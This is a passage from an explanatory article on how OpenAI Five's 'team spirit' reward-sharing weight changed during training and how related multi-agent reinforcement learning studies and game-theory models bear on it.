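| Local only | 24 of 60 |
| Global plus local, fixed weight | 36 of 60 |
| Global plus local, shrinking local weight | 43 of 60 |

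The order is what we would expect from OpenAI's reasoning, and the gap between purely global reward and the mixtures is large. The gap between a fixed and a shrinking weight is much less certain, since it comes to seven runs out of 60. The methods that converged more often also didn't always route better. On the medium-sized network, one kind of local reward alone kept the busiest link at 62% of capacity, compared with 67% and 73% for the two versions with a shrinking weight. Mao and colleagues describe their experiments as preliminary.

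They eventually recommended the fixed mixture because the shrinking weight was hard to get right. Their routers learned partly from stored experience, and a reward recorded much earlier in training no longer matched what the same action would earn now. This problem affected OpenAI Five less because it used each piece of experience only about once and soon discarded it. But its value function still had to adjust as the definition of the reward changed.

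Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Individual Reward Assisted Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, gave each agent two policies instead of blending the two rewards. The individual policy learns from the agent's own reward and chooses the actions during training. The team policy learns from the team's reward in the same games, and takes over once training is finished. A penalty on the difference between the two policies keeps them similar. Early in training, it mainly pulls the team policy towards the individual one, which learns faster. Later, it mainly pulls the individual policy towards the team one, so that the agents spend their time on play that benefits the team. The method therefore has its own schedule, but neither policy is trained on a mixture of the two rewards. Sheikh and Bölöni (2020), in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Problems with Combined Individual and Team Reward*,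 had a similar aim. Their method learns to maximise both rewards at once. On a task in which agents escort and defend someone, it performed better and more steadily than a standard multi-agent method that they adapted to the task.

Wang and colleagues compared their method with simpler ones in a football simulator, where the team earned a point only for a goal and each player earned individual rewards for good passes, shots, positioning and keeping the ball. They trained each method for 50 million steps, with four runs of each. The results give an unusually full picture of what each reward contributes:

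- With individual reward alone, the team improved quickly at first, but after about 15 million steps it scored fewer goals, apparently because the players had found ways to earn individual reward that didn't lead to goals.
- With team reward alone, the team learned slowly but ended level with the best method.
- With a fixed sum of the two, the team started fast and ended below the level that team reward alone achieved.
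- With separate policies, the team averaged six goals a game within 5 million steps, while every other method needed at least 20 million.

This supports OpenAI's reasoning that individual reward speeds up early training and that keeping it for too long lowers the final result. Switching abruptly from individual to team reward had mixed results. In football, a team that switched after 20 million steps began to score more. In another game, five predators chased two prey, and the team reward required at least two predators to catch the same prey together. Predators that switched to this reward gradually lost the ability to hunt.

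In the football experiment, however, individual rewards came often and the team reward came rarely, so the slow start with team reward may have had more to do with waiting for goals than with working out who deserved credit for them. Raising τ in OpenAI Five doesn't make rewards rarer, because at τ = 1 a hero still receives some reward every time anyone on its team kills a creep. The predators, by contrast, lost their steady supply of reward when they switched.

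### Teams that learn from team reward alone

Two studies of PPO found that methods that work out each agent's contribution do not have a large advantage over methods that don't, although we would expect one if shared reward makes learning so noisy. Both studies used the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge, a set of small StarCraft II battles in which each agent controls one unit and all agents receive the same team reward.

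Schroeder de Witt, Gupta and colleagues (2020), in *Is Independent Learning All You Need in the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge?*, trained each unit with PPO as if it were alone. Each unit had its own value estimates, based only on what it could observe, and treated the team reward as its own. They mainly compared this method with QMIX, which estimates the value of the team's combined action from a separate value for each agent, so that each agent gets an estimate of what its own choice is worth. The independent learners clearly beat QMIX on three difficult maps and matched it on several others.

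Schroeder de Witt and colleagues traced much of this success to clipping, PPO's limit on how far one batch can change the policy. Without clipping, the method did poorly on all six maps where they tested it, and learning more slowly did not fix the problem. They suggest that clipping helps when several agents learn at once because it prevents sudden changes that would upset what the others have learned. Clipping might also keep a policy from changing too much in response to a noisy batch. If so, OpenAI Five already had some protection against the noise that made a low τ attractive.

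Yu, Velu and colleagues (2021), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of PPO in Cooperative Multi-Agent Games*, extended the comparison to 23 StarCraft maps, a football simulator and two other sets of tasks. They judged earlier results for independent PPO to be worse than QMIX's overall, but with careful settings their own versions of PPO did at least as well as QMIX on most maps. In their football experiment, which comes closest to OpenAI's formula, each player received the sum of all players' individual rewards, which were frequent. This is the same as τ = 1 except for a constant multiplier. PPO succeeded in 66% to 95% of attempts, depending on the scenario, and QMIX in 3% to 16%.

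Their largest StarCraft battle pits 27 units against 30. Under the simple noise model, each of the 27 should need 27 times as many samples as with individual reward. Yet PPO won 94% of games when its value function could use information about the whole battle, and 70% when it could use only what each unit observed. QMIX won 39%. In the card game Hanabi, the two versions of PPO scored about the same with two players, but with five players the version with more information averaged 23.0 and the other 20.8. Both results fit the idea that a well-informed value function removes noise by predicting what will happen to teammates. OpenAI Five was well placed to benefit from this, because each hero's copy of the network observed nearly everything its whole team could see. However, Schroeder de Witt and colleagues had found that a value function with full information did substantially worse than a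 local one on several hard maps.

Similarly, in a small run where OpenAI rewarded only winning or losing, all five heroes always received the same reward. Berner and colleagues watched its games and thought the heroes played the opening less well than usual but had learned to coordinate fights towards the end.

These findings conflict with OpenAI's choice less than they seem to. Both PPO studies gave every method the same shared reward and compared ways of learning from it. Neither tested individual reward, so neither could show whether starting with it would have sped up early learning. They do count against a stronger claim that people sometimes make, that a team can't learn well without individual reward. Berner and colleagues made a narrower claim about how fast the heroes learned at the beginning. The football results of Wang and colleagues fit that claim, since training with team reward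 alone reached top performance, but much later. For a system that trained for ten months on thousands of processors, a faster start was worth having even if it made no difference to the final result.

Researchers are still looking for better individual rewards. *Speaking the Language of Teamwork* (2025) uses a large language model to rank situations from a single agent's point of view, then trains a reward function on the rankings. In one example, a simulated rescue with two agents, the learned reward rises when an agent makes an important turn towards a victim, well before the rescue that would earn the team its reward. It falls when the other agent makes progress while this one does nothing useful. Under OpenAI's blend, by contrast, a hero gains when a teammate does well, for any τ above zero. The learned reward's penalty discourages idleness, which equal sharing leaves unpunished, but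 it could also discourage an agent from standing aside when that is the most helpful thing to do. The example follows one agent for about 15 steps, too few to tell how often that happens.

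## How team spirit changed during the two training runs

OpenAI gave four different accounts of how far team spirit (τ) rose, covering at least three training runs. The table shows each as relative regard, the weight on a teammate's reward divided by the weight on the hero's own.

| Training run | Team spirit | Relative regard |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment of mid-2018, in the post that introduced OpenAI Five | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 |
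| Experiment of mid-2018, in OpenAI's description of the reward | 0.2 to 0.97 | 0.05 to 0.87 |
| OpenAI Five, June 2018 to April 2019 | 0.3 to 1 | 0.08 to 1 |
| Rerun, May to July 2019 | 0.3 to 0.8 | 0.08 to 0.44 |

The range in the first row is probably rounded from the one in the second. In its post, OpenAI described the system as of 6 June 2018 and linked to a description of the reward, probably the one that gives 0.2 and 0.97. If so, those figures come from an experiment that preceded the 30 June run and used a network with a quarter as many LSTM units as the final one. Greg Brockman, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, also described a rise from zero to one (quoted in Brightman, 2018, *Games Pushing AI to New Heights*).

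The starting date of the main run is somewhat uncertain. OpenAI (2018) reported on 6 August that the version that had just beaten a team of strong players contained parameters in training since 9 June, three weeks before the main run officially began. If the main run inherited those parameters, its heroes had already trained under a different team spirit before they started at 0.3. A fresh start in early July seems more likely, because Berner and colleagues describe a rapid early climb to a TrueSkill rating of 200, and OpenAI counted about a month and a half of training before The International in late August. The team that played on 5 August may have come from a separate line of training.

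### The run that beat the world champions

For the main run, Berner and colleagues give only the starting and final values of τ, 0.3 and 1. They mark the rise as smooth and say that such changes usually took one to three days. So τ probably stayed constant for most of the ten months, with short increases in between.

Team spirit had finished its last climb by 28 November 2018. Berner and colleagues mention that it was already at 1 when OpenAI added an item called Divine Rapier to the training game on that date. The heroes therefore trained on fully shared reward for at least the last five months or so of the run. That period was a smaller share of the run in policy updates than in calendar time. The item arrived at iteration 185,749, and the run had reached iteration 220,076 by 5 April 2019, so full sharing covered at least 16% of the iterations up to that date. It may have covered far more,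 since team spirit could have been at 1 for months before the item arrived.

Much else changed in those months:

| Date | Iteration | Change |
|---|---|---|
| 30 June 2018 | 1 | Training starts |
| 18 August | 84,432 | Each team has one courier instead of several |
| 26 August | 91,471 | The LSTM doubles in size |
| 27 September | 123,821 | More heroes join the pool |
| 28 November | 185,749 | Divine Rapier becomes available |
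| 14 December | 196,800 | The network takes control of buyback, which revives a dead hero for gold |
| 20 December | 203,241 | Dota 2 version 7.20 changes the map and items |
| 5 April 2019 | 220,076 | Dota 2 version 7.21 adds items and abilities |

OpenAI kept the learned weights through these changes by using a set of techniques it called surgery. The new network was meant to play as well as the old one initially. Suppose one layer computes y = W₁x + B₁ and the next computes z = W₂y + B₂. To make y longer, the developers gave its new entries random weights in W₁ and B₁ but zero weights in W₂. The new entries therefore had no effect on z at first, and the heroes played exactly as before. Training could then change the zero weights if the new entries proved useful. The developers could not get an exact match when they doubled the LSTM, because its units feed back into each other. They instead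 used small random weights, at the largest scale that did not noticeably lower the rating.

The developers also learned to introduce new actions gradually. When they first gave the network control of buyback in every game at once, it used the action worse than the old script had. The heroes then adapted their whole strategy to allies and enemies that often misused buyback, and their skill dropped. On later attempts the developers raised the share of games with the new action from 0% to 100%, and they went back and raised it more slowly if the rating fell. The same reasoning would apply to raising team spirit over days, because a jump in τ changes the reward for many habits at once, though Berner and colleagues do not give this as their reason.

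### The schedule of Rerun

OpenAI trained Rerun to measure how much time surgery had saved. It started from random weights on 18 May 2019, with the final network and game version, and ran until 12 July. The developers changed four settings during the run, each over one or two days.

| Start of the change | TrueSkill at the time | Setting |
|---|---|---|
| Day 13, iteration 15,000 | 210 | Team spirit, from 0.3 to 0.8 |
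| Day 20, iteration 23,000 | 232 | Horizon, from 180 to 360 seconds |
| Day 33, iteration 43,000 | 245 | Entropy coefficient, from 0.01 to 0.001 |
| Day 42, iteration 54,000 | 258 | Learning rate, from 0.00005 to 0.000005 |

The horizon is another way to express the discount factor γ. It equals the time per step divided by 1 − γ. The half-life used earlier is about 0.69 times the horizon, so a horizon of 180 seconds means a half-life of about two minutes. The entropy coefficient sets the size of a bonus for keeping choices random, which encourages the heroes to try new actions. The learning rate sets how far each update moves the weights.

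Team spirit was the first of the four to change, and the other three stayed the same for a week afterward. The rating rose by 22 points that week, which is a large gain. But it had risen by 210 points in the previous 13 days, and nobody trained a second copy with team spirit held at 0.3, so sharing could account for most of the 22 points or none of them.

The later steps of the plan included raising τ to 1 and using a horizon of 840 seconds. Rerun overtook OpenAI Five before reaching these steps, and OpenAI stopped the run once it had confirmed that the final code could reproduce the earlier result. By then Rerun won over 98% of its games against the final OpenAI Five, using about a fifth as much computation.

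Rerun at least shows that full sharing was not needed to play better than the team that beat the world champions. During its training, a point of reward earned by a teammate never counted for even half as much to a hero as one it earned itself, although every hero received the team rewards for towers and victory in full.

We can't conclude that 0.8 is a better setting than 1, because Rerun had several other advantages over OpenAI Five. For example, Rerun trained only on version 7.21 of the game, which the two played on, while OpenAI Five trained on it for 17 days after nine months on older versions. The same bias affects the TrueSkill ratings of early versions of OpenAI Five. OpenAI warned of it in an earlier comparison, in which the version of OpenAI Five that beat OG won 99.9% of games against the one that had played at The International.

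Surgery was probably a handicap too. OpenAI Five levelled off at a lower skill than Rerun reached, and Berner and colleagues treat this as a shortcoming of surgery that future work should address. Their tools could add parts to a network but could remove almost none, so obsolete inputs stayed. One leftover was a block of 128 learned numbers from an abandoned attempt to randomize team spirit between games. A developer happened to replace them all with zeros, and the altered network won about 55% of its games against the unaltered one. Training had not produced this improvement, apparently because the change raised the win rate without raising the shaped reward.

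The two runs also followed different schedules. During OpenAI Five's training, the developers experimented with many settings and reversed some of the changes. In the days before The International, they repeatedly changed the learning rate in the hope of a late improvement. Rerun followed a short plan based on lessons from those experiments. An advantage from any of these differences could hide whether raising team spirit from 0.8 to 1 helped or hurt.

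### From stealing kills to saving teammates

The most direct description of how heroes changed as team spirit rose comes from the earlier experiments. *OpenAI built gaming bots that can work as a team* (Gershgorn, 2018) reported that the heroes at first played selfishly and stole kills from each other, then began to work together when the developers turned team spirit up. Brooke Chan, an engineer on the project, told Gershgorn that "they start caring more about team fighting, and saving one another". The article appeared on 25 June 2018, five days before the main run began. Team spirit rose over the course of training, not within a match as the article's wording suggests.

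The reward formula predicts both halves of this account. Suppose a kill brings a net solo reward of g to whichever hero lands the last blow. A hero that takes the kill receives (1 − 0.8τ)g, and a hero that leaves it to a teammate receives 0.2τg, so stealing the kill gains the hero (1 − τ)g. This gain falls from 0.8g at τ = 0.2 to 0.03g at τ = 0.97, which leaves heroes little reason to compete for kills. A hero still has no immediate reason to prefer that a teammate gets the kill.

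A rescue that brings the rescuer nothing else requires it to value the teammate's reward. At τ = 0.2, sparing a teammate the 3-point loss of a death is worth about 0.14 points of the rescuer's own reward, enough to offset casting a spell that uses a fifth of its mana. At τ = 0.97 it is worth 2.6 points, so the rescuer could lose most of its own health and still gain reward overall. If the heroes really did move from stealing kills to giving up their own health or mana to rescue teammates, that is the change a rising τ should produce.

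The evidence for it is thin, however. Chan gave a general impression, and neither she nor Gershgorn reported how many rescues there were or what the rescuers lost. A selfish hero also has reasons to save a teammate. A living ally can help win the fight and protect a tower, and denying the enemy a kill lowers the enemy team's average reward, which is subtracted from each hero's own.

### Fighting and moving as a group

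Other habits that look like teamwork are weaker evidence, because they could also benefit a selfish hero. The Register's *What does it take for an OpenAI bot to best Dota 2* quotes Chan on how the heroes learned to give up their own vulnerable territory to take some of the enemy's. Towers bring the same reward or loss to all five heroes at every value of τ, so each hero gains individually if the enemy towers taken are worth more than the towers lost.

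Early in training, the heroes preferred large group fights to gathering resources, according to Berner and colleagues. They won in under 20 minutes if the first fights went well, and often lost after more than 45 minutes if the enemy avoided fighting. Later they became more selective about fights and gathered resources when they were behind. So play looked most collective when team spirit was probably low. A selfish hero has good reason to join four allies in a fight, since it is safer among them and may land the killing blow.

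The heroes also went through a stage of walking down a single lane (one of the three main paths between the bases) as a group of five and attacking whatever they met. Berner and colleagues considered this a trap because short-term reward was high but the team lost the gold and experience available in the other two lanes. A team that cared only about its total would often have split up. To break the habit, OpenAI assigned heroes to lanes at random in training and penalized them 0.15 points for every second in the wrong one, so three seconds outweighed the reward for a creep. A later test found that the assignments made little difference. Yet OpenAI also listed the five-hero push, an attack by the whole team on one lane, among the advanced strategies that the heroes learned after long training. Walking together can be a bad habit or a skilled attack, depending on the timing, and in both cases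 each hero may be following its own reward.

Some of the aggression came from the rules, which then gave each hero its own invulnerable courier. OpenAI Five led by 13 kills to 4 after ten minutes in the first game of the match on 5 August 2018, according to PC Gamer's *How the OpenAI Five tore apart a team of Dota 2 pros*. OpenAI's *The International 2018* (2018) attributes the system's characteristic high-pressure style to these couriers, because a constant supply of healing items let the heroes keep attacking when they would normally have had to retreat. The developers had begun training with a single courier only six days earlier.

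How the heroes divided resources is harder to interpret. In June 2018, OpenAI noted that they gave a lot of early gold and experience to support heroes, which human teams usually put last. By the end of the main run, they favoured their strongest heroes instead. They seem to have learned in the meantime where gold does the most good, which raising τ does not teach. Leaving gold to a stronger teammate looks like a better sign of regard than fighting side by side, because it lowers a hero's immediate reward when τ is below 1. But at τ = 0.97, where the earlier experiment ended, that loss was already close to zero.

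### A longer horizon can look like team spirit

The discount factor changed along with team spirit in each of these runs. In the mid-2018 experiment, OpenAI lengthened the half-life of rewards from 46 seconds to five minutes. In the main run, the horizon grew from 60 to 840 seconds, so the half-life rose from about 42 seconds to almost ten minutes.

This matters because many acts that help a teammate benefit the whole team later. Winning instead of losing is worth 10 points to each hero, 5 for the victory and 5 because the enemy does not receive that reward. If a hero gives up some gold and this raises its team's chance of winning ten minutes later by 10 percentage points, the higher chance is worth 1 point to that hero before discounting, whatever the value of τ.

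| Horizon | Present value to the hero |
|---|---|
| 60 seconds | Less than 0.0001 |
| 180 seconds | 0.04 |
| 360 seconds | 0.19 |
| 840 seconds | 0.49 |

With a horizon of 180 seconds, the hero should not give up even one creep, worth 0.4 points early in the game, for this benefit. With a horizon of 840 seconds it should, even if it receives no share of its teammates' rewards. If heroes start leaving creeps to stronger allies, that alone does not show whether the cause is more reward sharing or a longer horizon.

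The other settings could also have affected teamwork. A lower entropy coefficient makes each hero's choices less random, which probably makes it easier for the other four to coordinate with it. A lower learning rate lets a policy keep fine adjustments that larger updates would disrupt. In the main run, the developers changed settings when they saw progress level off, so a rise in τ may often have coincided with other attempts to restart improvement, which would make its effect harder to isolate.

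OpenAI did run a controlled test of the horizon late in training. It took a skilled team trained with a horizon of 180 seconds and continued training copies of it with several different horizons, keeping one at 180. Copies with longer horizons won more games against the starting version, up to the longest horizon tried, which was between 6 and 12 minutes. An equivalent test for team spirit would have continued training Rerun from its last day, with one copy at 0.8 and another at 1. OpenAI's comparison of fixed team-spirit values ended much earlier in training.

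### Divine Rapier

One episode suggests that the order of changes mattered as well as the settings. Divine Rapier is a powerful, expensive weapon that a hero drops on death, and anyone on either team can then pick it up. OpenAI added it to the main run without noticeable trouble. When OpenAI included it in Rerun, where every item was available from the start, the heroes' reward and rating began to fall as they started to use it. The developers repeated the experiment with the item banned, and the rating continued to rise.

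Berner and colleagues hypothesize that the difference arose because the heroes in Rerun met the item while much of their reward was still individual, whereas those in the main run met it only after team spirit had reached 1. An item that moves between heroes may have made rewards too variable for the value function to learn to predict.

They do not work out why sharing would help, but the way the rewards are blended suggests a reason. Suppose the weapon brings its holder an extra 5 points. If it passes to a teammate, the first hero's blended reward falls by 5(1 − τ), which is 3.5 points at τ = 0.3, 1 point at τ = 0.8 and nothing at τ = 1. With full sharing, the value function does not have to predict which ally will carry the weapon. If an enemy picks it up, the hero that dropped it loses 4.8 points at τ = 0.3 and each teammate loses 1.3, whereas every hero loses 2 points at τ = 1. The team's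 total loss is the same, but at τ = 1 each hero's loss does not depend on who was holding the weapon. The individual part of the reward would therefore be the noisier one here, the reverse of the situation early in training.

Skill is an equally plausible explanation. The heroes in the main run had trained for five months when the weapon appeared, and may already have been good at staying alive and judging when a fight was worth the risk. Heroes that die often would mostly lose the weapon to their enemies, because they drop it on death. Giving the weapon to beginners at τ = 1 and to experts at τ = 0.3 could separate the two explanations, but Berner and colleagues report neither test.

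## How much sharing makes cooperation pay

OpenAI did not report how often its heroes helped each other at each value of team spirit (τ), so it is unclear whether they became more cooperative gradually or suddenly. In some games simple enough to solve exactly, the best action changes abruptly even when τ rises gradually.

### A threshold in the Prisoner's Dilemma

The Prisoner's Dilemma is the standard example of a social dilemma, a situation in which each agent gains by not cooperating, though all do better if all cooperate. Suppose two players each decide whether to cooperate by giving up 2 points so that the other gains 4. If both cooperate, each gets 2 points. If neither does, each gets 0. If only one cooperates, it loses 2 points and the other gains 4. Whatever the other does, a player is 2 points better off if it defects (doesn't cooperate). Two players who maximise their own rewards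 therefore both defect and get 0 instead of 2.

Now let them share reward by OpenAI's formula. In a team of two, the weight on a player's own reward is 1 − τ/2 and the weight on its partner's is τ/2, so cooperating changes the player's blended reward by

−2 × (1 − τ/2) + 4 × τ/2 = 3τ − 2

This is negative when τ is below 2/3 and positive above it. The partner's choice does not appear in the formula, so when τ is above 2/3, cooperating is a dominant action, meaning a player does better by cooperating whatever its partner does. At the threshold, relative regard is 1/2 because the partner gains twice as much as the player gives up.

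| τ | Both cooperate | Cooperating alone | Defecting alone | Both defect | Best action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | −2 | 4 | 0 | Defect |
| 0.5 | 2 | −0.5 | 2.5 | 0 | Defect |
| 0.6 | 2 | −0.2 | 2.2 | 0 | Defect |
| 0.7 | 2 | 0.1 | 1.9 | 0 | Cooperate |
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | Cooperate |

Raising τ from 0.6 to 0.7 changes no reward in the table by more than 0.3 points, but two players who choose the best action go from 0 points each to 2 points each.

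In a trained policy, this jump would be slightly more gradual. Suppose training includes a bonus for random choices, as OpenAI's did, with an entropy coefficient of 0.01. The policy that maximises reward plus bonus then cooperates 12% of the time at τ = 0.66 and 98% of the time at τ = 0.68. Learning is also slow near the threshold. At τ = 0.68, cooperating is worth only 0.04 points more than defecting, a difference that chance variation in the rewards could easily hide. If τ keeps rising while the players learn, their behaviour might not change until τ is well above 2/3.

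### Several stable outcomes, or several steps

In the Prisoner's Dilemma above, the points a player loses by cooperating and the points the partner gains are the same whatever the partner does. Willis and colleagues also analyse the Stag Hunt, where a player does better by cooperating only if the partner cooperates too. In their version, two players who cooperate get 4 points each and two who defect get 1 each. If only one cooperates, it gets 0 and the other gets 3.

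Without sharing, a player should cooperate if it thinks its partner is more than 50% likely to do so. With sharing, the required probability is (1 − 1.5τ)/2. It falls to 25% at τ = 1/3 and to zero at τ = 2/3, where cooperating becomes dominant.

When τ is below 2/3, the pair has two stable outcomes. Players who already cooperate have no reason to stop, even at τ = 0, and players who already defect have no reason to start until τ reaches 2/3. Of two pairs trained at the same τ, one could therefore cooperate and the other defect because of what they learned earlier. If raising τ led a pair to cooperate, that cooperation might persist after τ was lowered again.

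Cooperation can also increase in steps as τ rises. In an example from Willis and colleagues' 2025 paper, players each have one dollar and can put any part of it into a common fund. The fund multiplies contributions by a large factor up to some limit and by a smaller factor beyond it, then divides the total equally. With five players and factors of 4 and 2, each player does best under OpenAI's blend by contributing nothing when τ is below 0.25, exactly the limit when τ is between 0.25 and 0.75, and the whole dollar when τ is above 0.75.

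Dota 2 probably has many such steps. In the simplified examples earlier, dying for a first-tier tower raises a hero's reward when τ is above 0.31, while dying to save two teammates does so only above 0.83. A hero faces thousands of other choices, each with its own gains and losses. Even if each choice switched abruptly, the hero's overall tendency to help could rise almost smoothly as τ increases.

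### Hamilton's rule

The biologist W. D. Hamilton proposed in 1964 that natural selection favours helping a relative when

rb > c

where c is the cost to the helper, b is the benefit to the relative, and r is their relatedness, a measure of how likely they are to share the same genes. For full siblings r is 1/2, so a sacrifice has to bring a sibling more than twice what it costs.

With blended rewards, relative regard takes the place of r. Setting it equal to c/b gives the τ at which helping starts to pay in a team of n agents:

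τ = n(c/b) / (1 + (n − 1)(c/b))

| Benefit divided by cost | Two agents | Five agents | Ten agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.83 | 0.91 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.71 | 0.83 |
| 5 | 0.33 | 0.56 | 0.71 |
| 10 | 0.18 | 0.36 | 0.53 |

The benefit here is the total for all teammates, so it doesn't matter how it is divided among them. The threshold rises with team size because, at a given τ, relative regard is lower in a larger team.

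Biologists can rarely measure the costs and benefits of helping well enough to test Hamilton's rule precisely. *A Quantitative Test of Hamilton's Rule for the Evolution of Altruism* (Waibel, Floreano and Keller, 2011) tested it on simulated robots. The robots foraged in groups and evolved over hundreds of generations. A robot that found food could keep the reward or share it with its group. The researchers set the costs, benefits and relatedness themselves, and found that the rule accurately predicted the minimum relatedness at which sharing evolved.

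The comparison between relatedness and team spirit has limits. Relatedness is a statistical fact about two animals' genes, whereas τ is a number that a designer chooses and can change quickly without altering the agents. Relatedness can also be high when τ is low. OpenAI Five's heroes have identical weights, which makes them comparable to clones, whose relatedness is 1. Under Hamilton's rule, selection would favour any sacrifice that gains a teammate more than the hero loses, but training discouraged many of these sacrifices when τ was low.

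The conflict would have disappeared if the developers had tried many sets of weights, scored each by the total reward of five identical copies playing as a team, and kept the best. This method would have favoured helpful heroes at every τ, because blending moves reward between teammates without changing the total.

### The least sharing that resolves a dilemma

Willis and colleagues turn the threshold into a measure of how hard it is to get agents to cooperate in a given game. They ask for the largest share of its own reward that every agent can keep while cooperation remains dominant, and call this the game's symmetrical self-interest level. For the Prisoner's Dilemma with n players it is

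s* = b / (b + c(n − 1))

When the benefit of cooperating is twice the cost, cooperation pays only if each player keeps no more than two-thirds of their own reward in a team of two, or one-third in a team of five. These shares correspond to the team spirit values of 0.67 and 0.83 in the table above.

Agents can often keep more of their own reward if they don't have to share equally with everyone. Willis and colleagues give an example with three players in a ring, where each can give up 1 point so that the next player gains 3. For cooperation to be worthwhile under equal sharing, each player can keep at most three-fifths of its reward. If each player shares only with the one whose help it depends on, it can keep three-quarters. Targeting brings no advantage when everyone's help benefits everyone else equally. OpenAI's blend cannot target sharing, because it gives a hero's healer the same share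 of that hero's reward as a teammate on the far side of the map.

Their strict standard requires cooperation to be the best choice whatever the others do. They contrast it with an earlier, weaker measure by Apt and Schäfer, which requires only that the best outcome for the group be stable once the players reach it. The Stag Hunt meets the weaker standard without any sharing, but meets the strict one only when players keep at most two-thirds of their rewards. The weaker standard may be enough to sustain existing cooperation, but it does not ensure that selfish agents will start to cooperate.

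Sharing can also give agents the right motives without determining what each should do. In another of the paper's games, three people decide whether to pay their taxes, and the group does best when exactly two pay. If they share all rewards equally, everyone wants that outcome, but the rewards don't determine who should be exempt. The players could agree in advance on who is exempt, then use unequal transfers to make the plan dominant. Equal sharing can't do this because it treats all three alike.

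### Early experiments with different weights

These calculations assume that agents find the best action, which learning agents often fail to do. In an early experiment, Tampuu and colleagues trained two agents to play the video game Pong with rewards that ranged from competitive to cooperative. The player who missed the ball always lost 1 point, while the other player's reward was set between 1 and −1. The agents learned to score efficiently at 1 and to keep the ball in play for as long as possible at −1, and the settings in between produced a progression from one style to the other. The experiment did not blend the players' rewards as OpenAI did. In ordinary Pong, one player's gain is the other's loss, so a full blend would always give both players zero and leave them nothing to learn from.

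Peysakhovich and Lerer studied Stag Hunts, including some played from raw images. They found that rewarding agents partly for their partners' success made good outcomes more likely, even when only one agent in the group received the altered reward. This fits the calculation above, in which sharing lowers the confidence a player needs before it risks cooperating. One agent that cooperates more readily also makes cooperation safer for its partners.

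McKee and colleagues based their agents' rewards on social value orientation, a psychological measure of how people weigh their own outcomes against other people's. They compared populations in which every agent had the same orientation with populations in which orientations varied. Willis and colleagues report that this study found some evidence that rewards were more equal in the mixed populations. OpenAI Five could not have shown such an effect, because all five heroes had the same τ.

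### Sharing within smaller teams

Radke, Larson and Brecht (2022), in *Exploring the Benefits of Teams in Multiagent Learning*, varied the size of the group that shares reward. They divided a population into teams of equal size and gave each agent its team's average reward. In the terms used here, τ was 1 within a team, and an agent's reward included nothing from agents outside the team.

In one experiment, 30 agents met in pairs to play a Prisoner's Dilemma with a cost (c) of 1 and a benefit (b) of 2, 5 or 10. Radke and colleagues calculated that cooperating is beneficial on average if the chance of meeting a teammate is at least 2c/(b + c), which is 67%, 33% and 18% for the three benefits. An agent was equally likely to meet a member of any team, so with five teams the chance of meeting a teammate was 20%.

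The agents cooperated more than this condition predicts. When the benefit was 5 or 10, they earned about as much in every division into teams of two or more as they did in a single team of 30. The condition favoured defecting in seven of those 12 cases.

However, the condition assumes that agents do not know whom they are facing, and in the experiment they could see their partner's team before choosing. The best immediate choice for an agent that can see this is always to help teammates and defect against everyone else. With five teams of six, the agents did this when the benefit was 2, but eventually helped outsiders too when it was 5.

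Radke and colleagues suggest that this resembles the way people extend cooperation from relatives to other groups through reciprocity. Poor credit assignment could also explain it. Helping an outsider loses the team 1 point, but each agent's reward also depends on what its five teammates gain or lose in their own games. Those results vary more when the benefit is larger, so the 1-point loss is harder to detect. The agents may have kept helping outsiders because they never learned that defecting earned more.

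Radke and colleagues also tested teams in Cleanup, a game in which agents earn a point for every apple they collect. Apples grow only if someone cleans a nearby river, and cleaning earns nothing. Six agents earned more when split into two teams of three or three teams of two than when they all formed one team. They earned the least without teams, because most collected apples and left the cleaning to others.

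### When partial sharing beats full sharing

In *The Importance of Credo in Multiagent Learning*, Radke, Larson and Brecht (2022) varied both how much agents share and with whom. An agent's "credo" is a set of three weights, adding up to 1, on its own reward, its team's average reward and the whole population's average reward. If the team weight is zero, this is the same as OpenAI's blend, with τ as the weight on the population's average.

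They again used Cleanup, with six agents in three teams of two. They tested all 21 combinations of weights in steps of 0.2 and trained each one eight times. These are the average rewards they give for four of the combinations:

| Own reward | Team average | Population average | Mean reward per agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 230.3 |
| 0.2 | 0 | 0.8 | 305.5 |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 0 | 299.4 |
| 0.4 | 0.6 | 0 | 249.8 |

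Reducing τ from 1 to 0.8 raised the average reward by 33%. Radke and colleagues point out that earlier studies, including McKee's, found that agents did best in Cleanup when they pursued everyone's reward. Purely individual reward still gave the worst result of all 21 combinations.

The difference came from how the agents divided the work. With full sharing, four agents usually cleaned the river and two collected apples. At τ = 0.8, two cleaned and four collected. An agent then received 0.33 points for each apple it collected and 0.13 for each apple another agent collected. With full sharing, it received 0.17 for either.

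Under full sharing, every agent would have earned more if two of the cleaners had switched to collecting apples, so the reward gave the agents an incentive to switch. They failed to discover this, probably because an agent that tried collecting apples could barely detect the effect on its own reward. The 33% gap therefore measures how much harder full sharing made learning in this game, and does not show that agents need to be selfish to cooperate well.

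The best τ in this experiment, 0.8, was also the final value in OpenAI's Rerun, probably by coincidence. Radke and colleagues tested τ only in steps of 0.2, so the true optimum could lie anywhere between 0.6 and 1, and it would depend on the game and the number of agents.

Radke, Larson and colleagues (2023), in *Towards a Better Understanding of Learning with Multiagent Teams*, try to explain why moderate amounts of sharing work well. They describe a game in which visiting one location earns nothing but makes a reward available at a second. An agent on its own has to learn that the unrewarded visit leads to a later reward. If it shares reward with a teammate who is collecting at the second location, it receives some reward while at the first, which makes it easier to learn that the visit is useful.

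This advantage fades as the team grows, because each agent's reward approaches the team average and carries less information about what that agent did. Radke and colleagues prove that this information approaches zero as the team becomes very large. The noise model given earlier leads to a similar conclusion.

They tested this in a version of the game with two extra, useless locations. A single agent earned 25.2% of the best possible reward and a team of two earned 66.5%, while larger teams brought diminishing returns. In Cleanup, teams of two and four did best. With four agents, two cleaned different parts of the river. With six, three cleaned, and two of them mostly worked on the same stretch.

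The Cleanup result is hard to attribute to team size alone, because Radke and colleagues increased the number of agents on the map along with the size of the team. If the orchard can produce only a limited number of apples, the average reward will eventually fall as agents are added, even if they learn perfectly. The earlier comparison, which divided six agents into teams in different ways, avoids this problem and also favoured the smaller teams.

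### Finding the threshold by training

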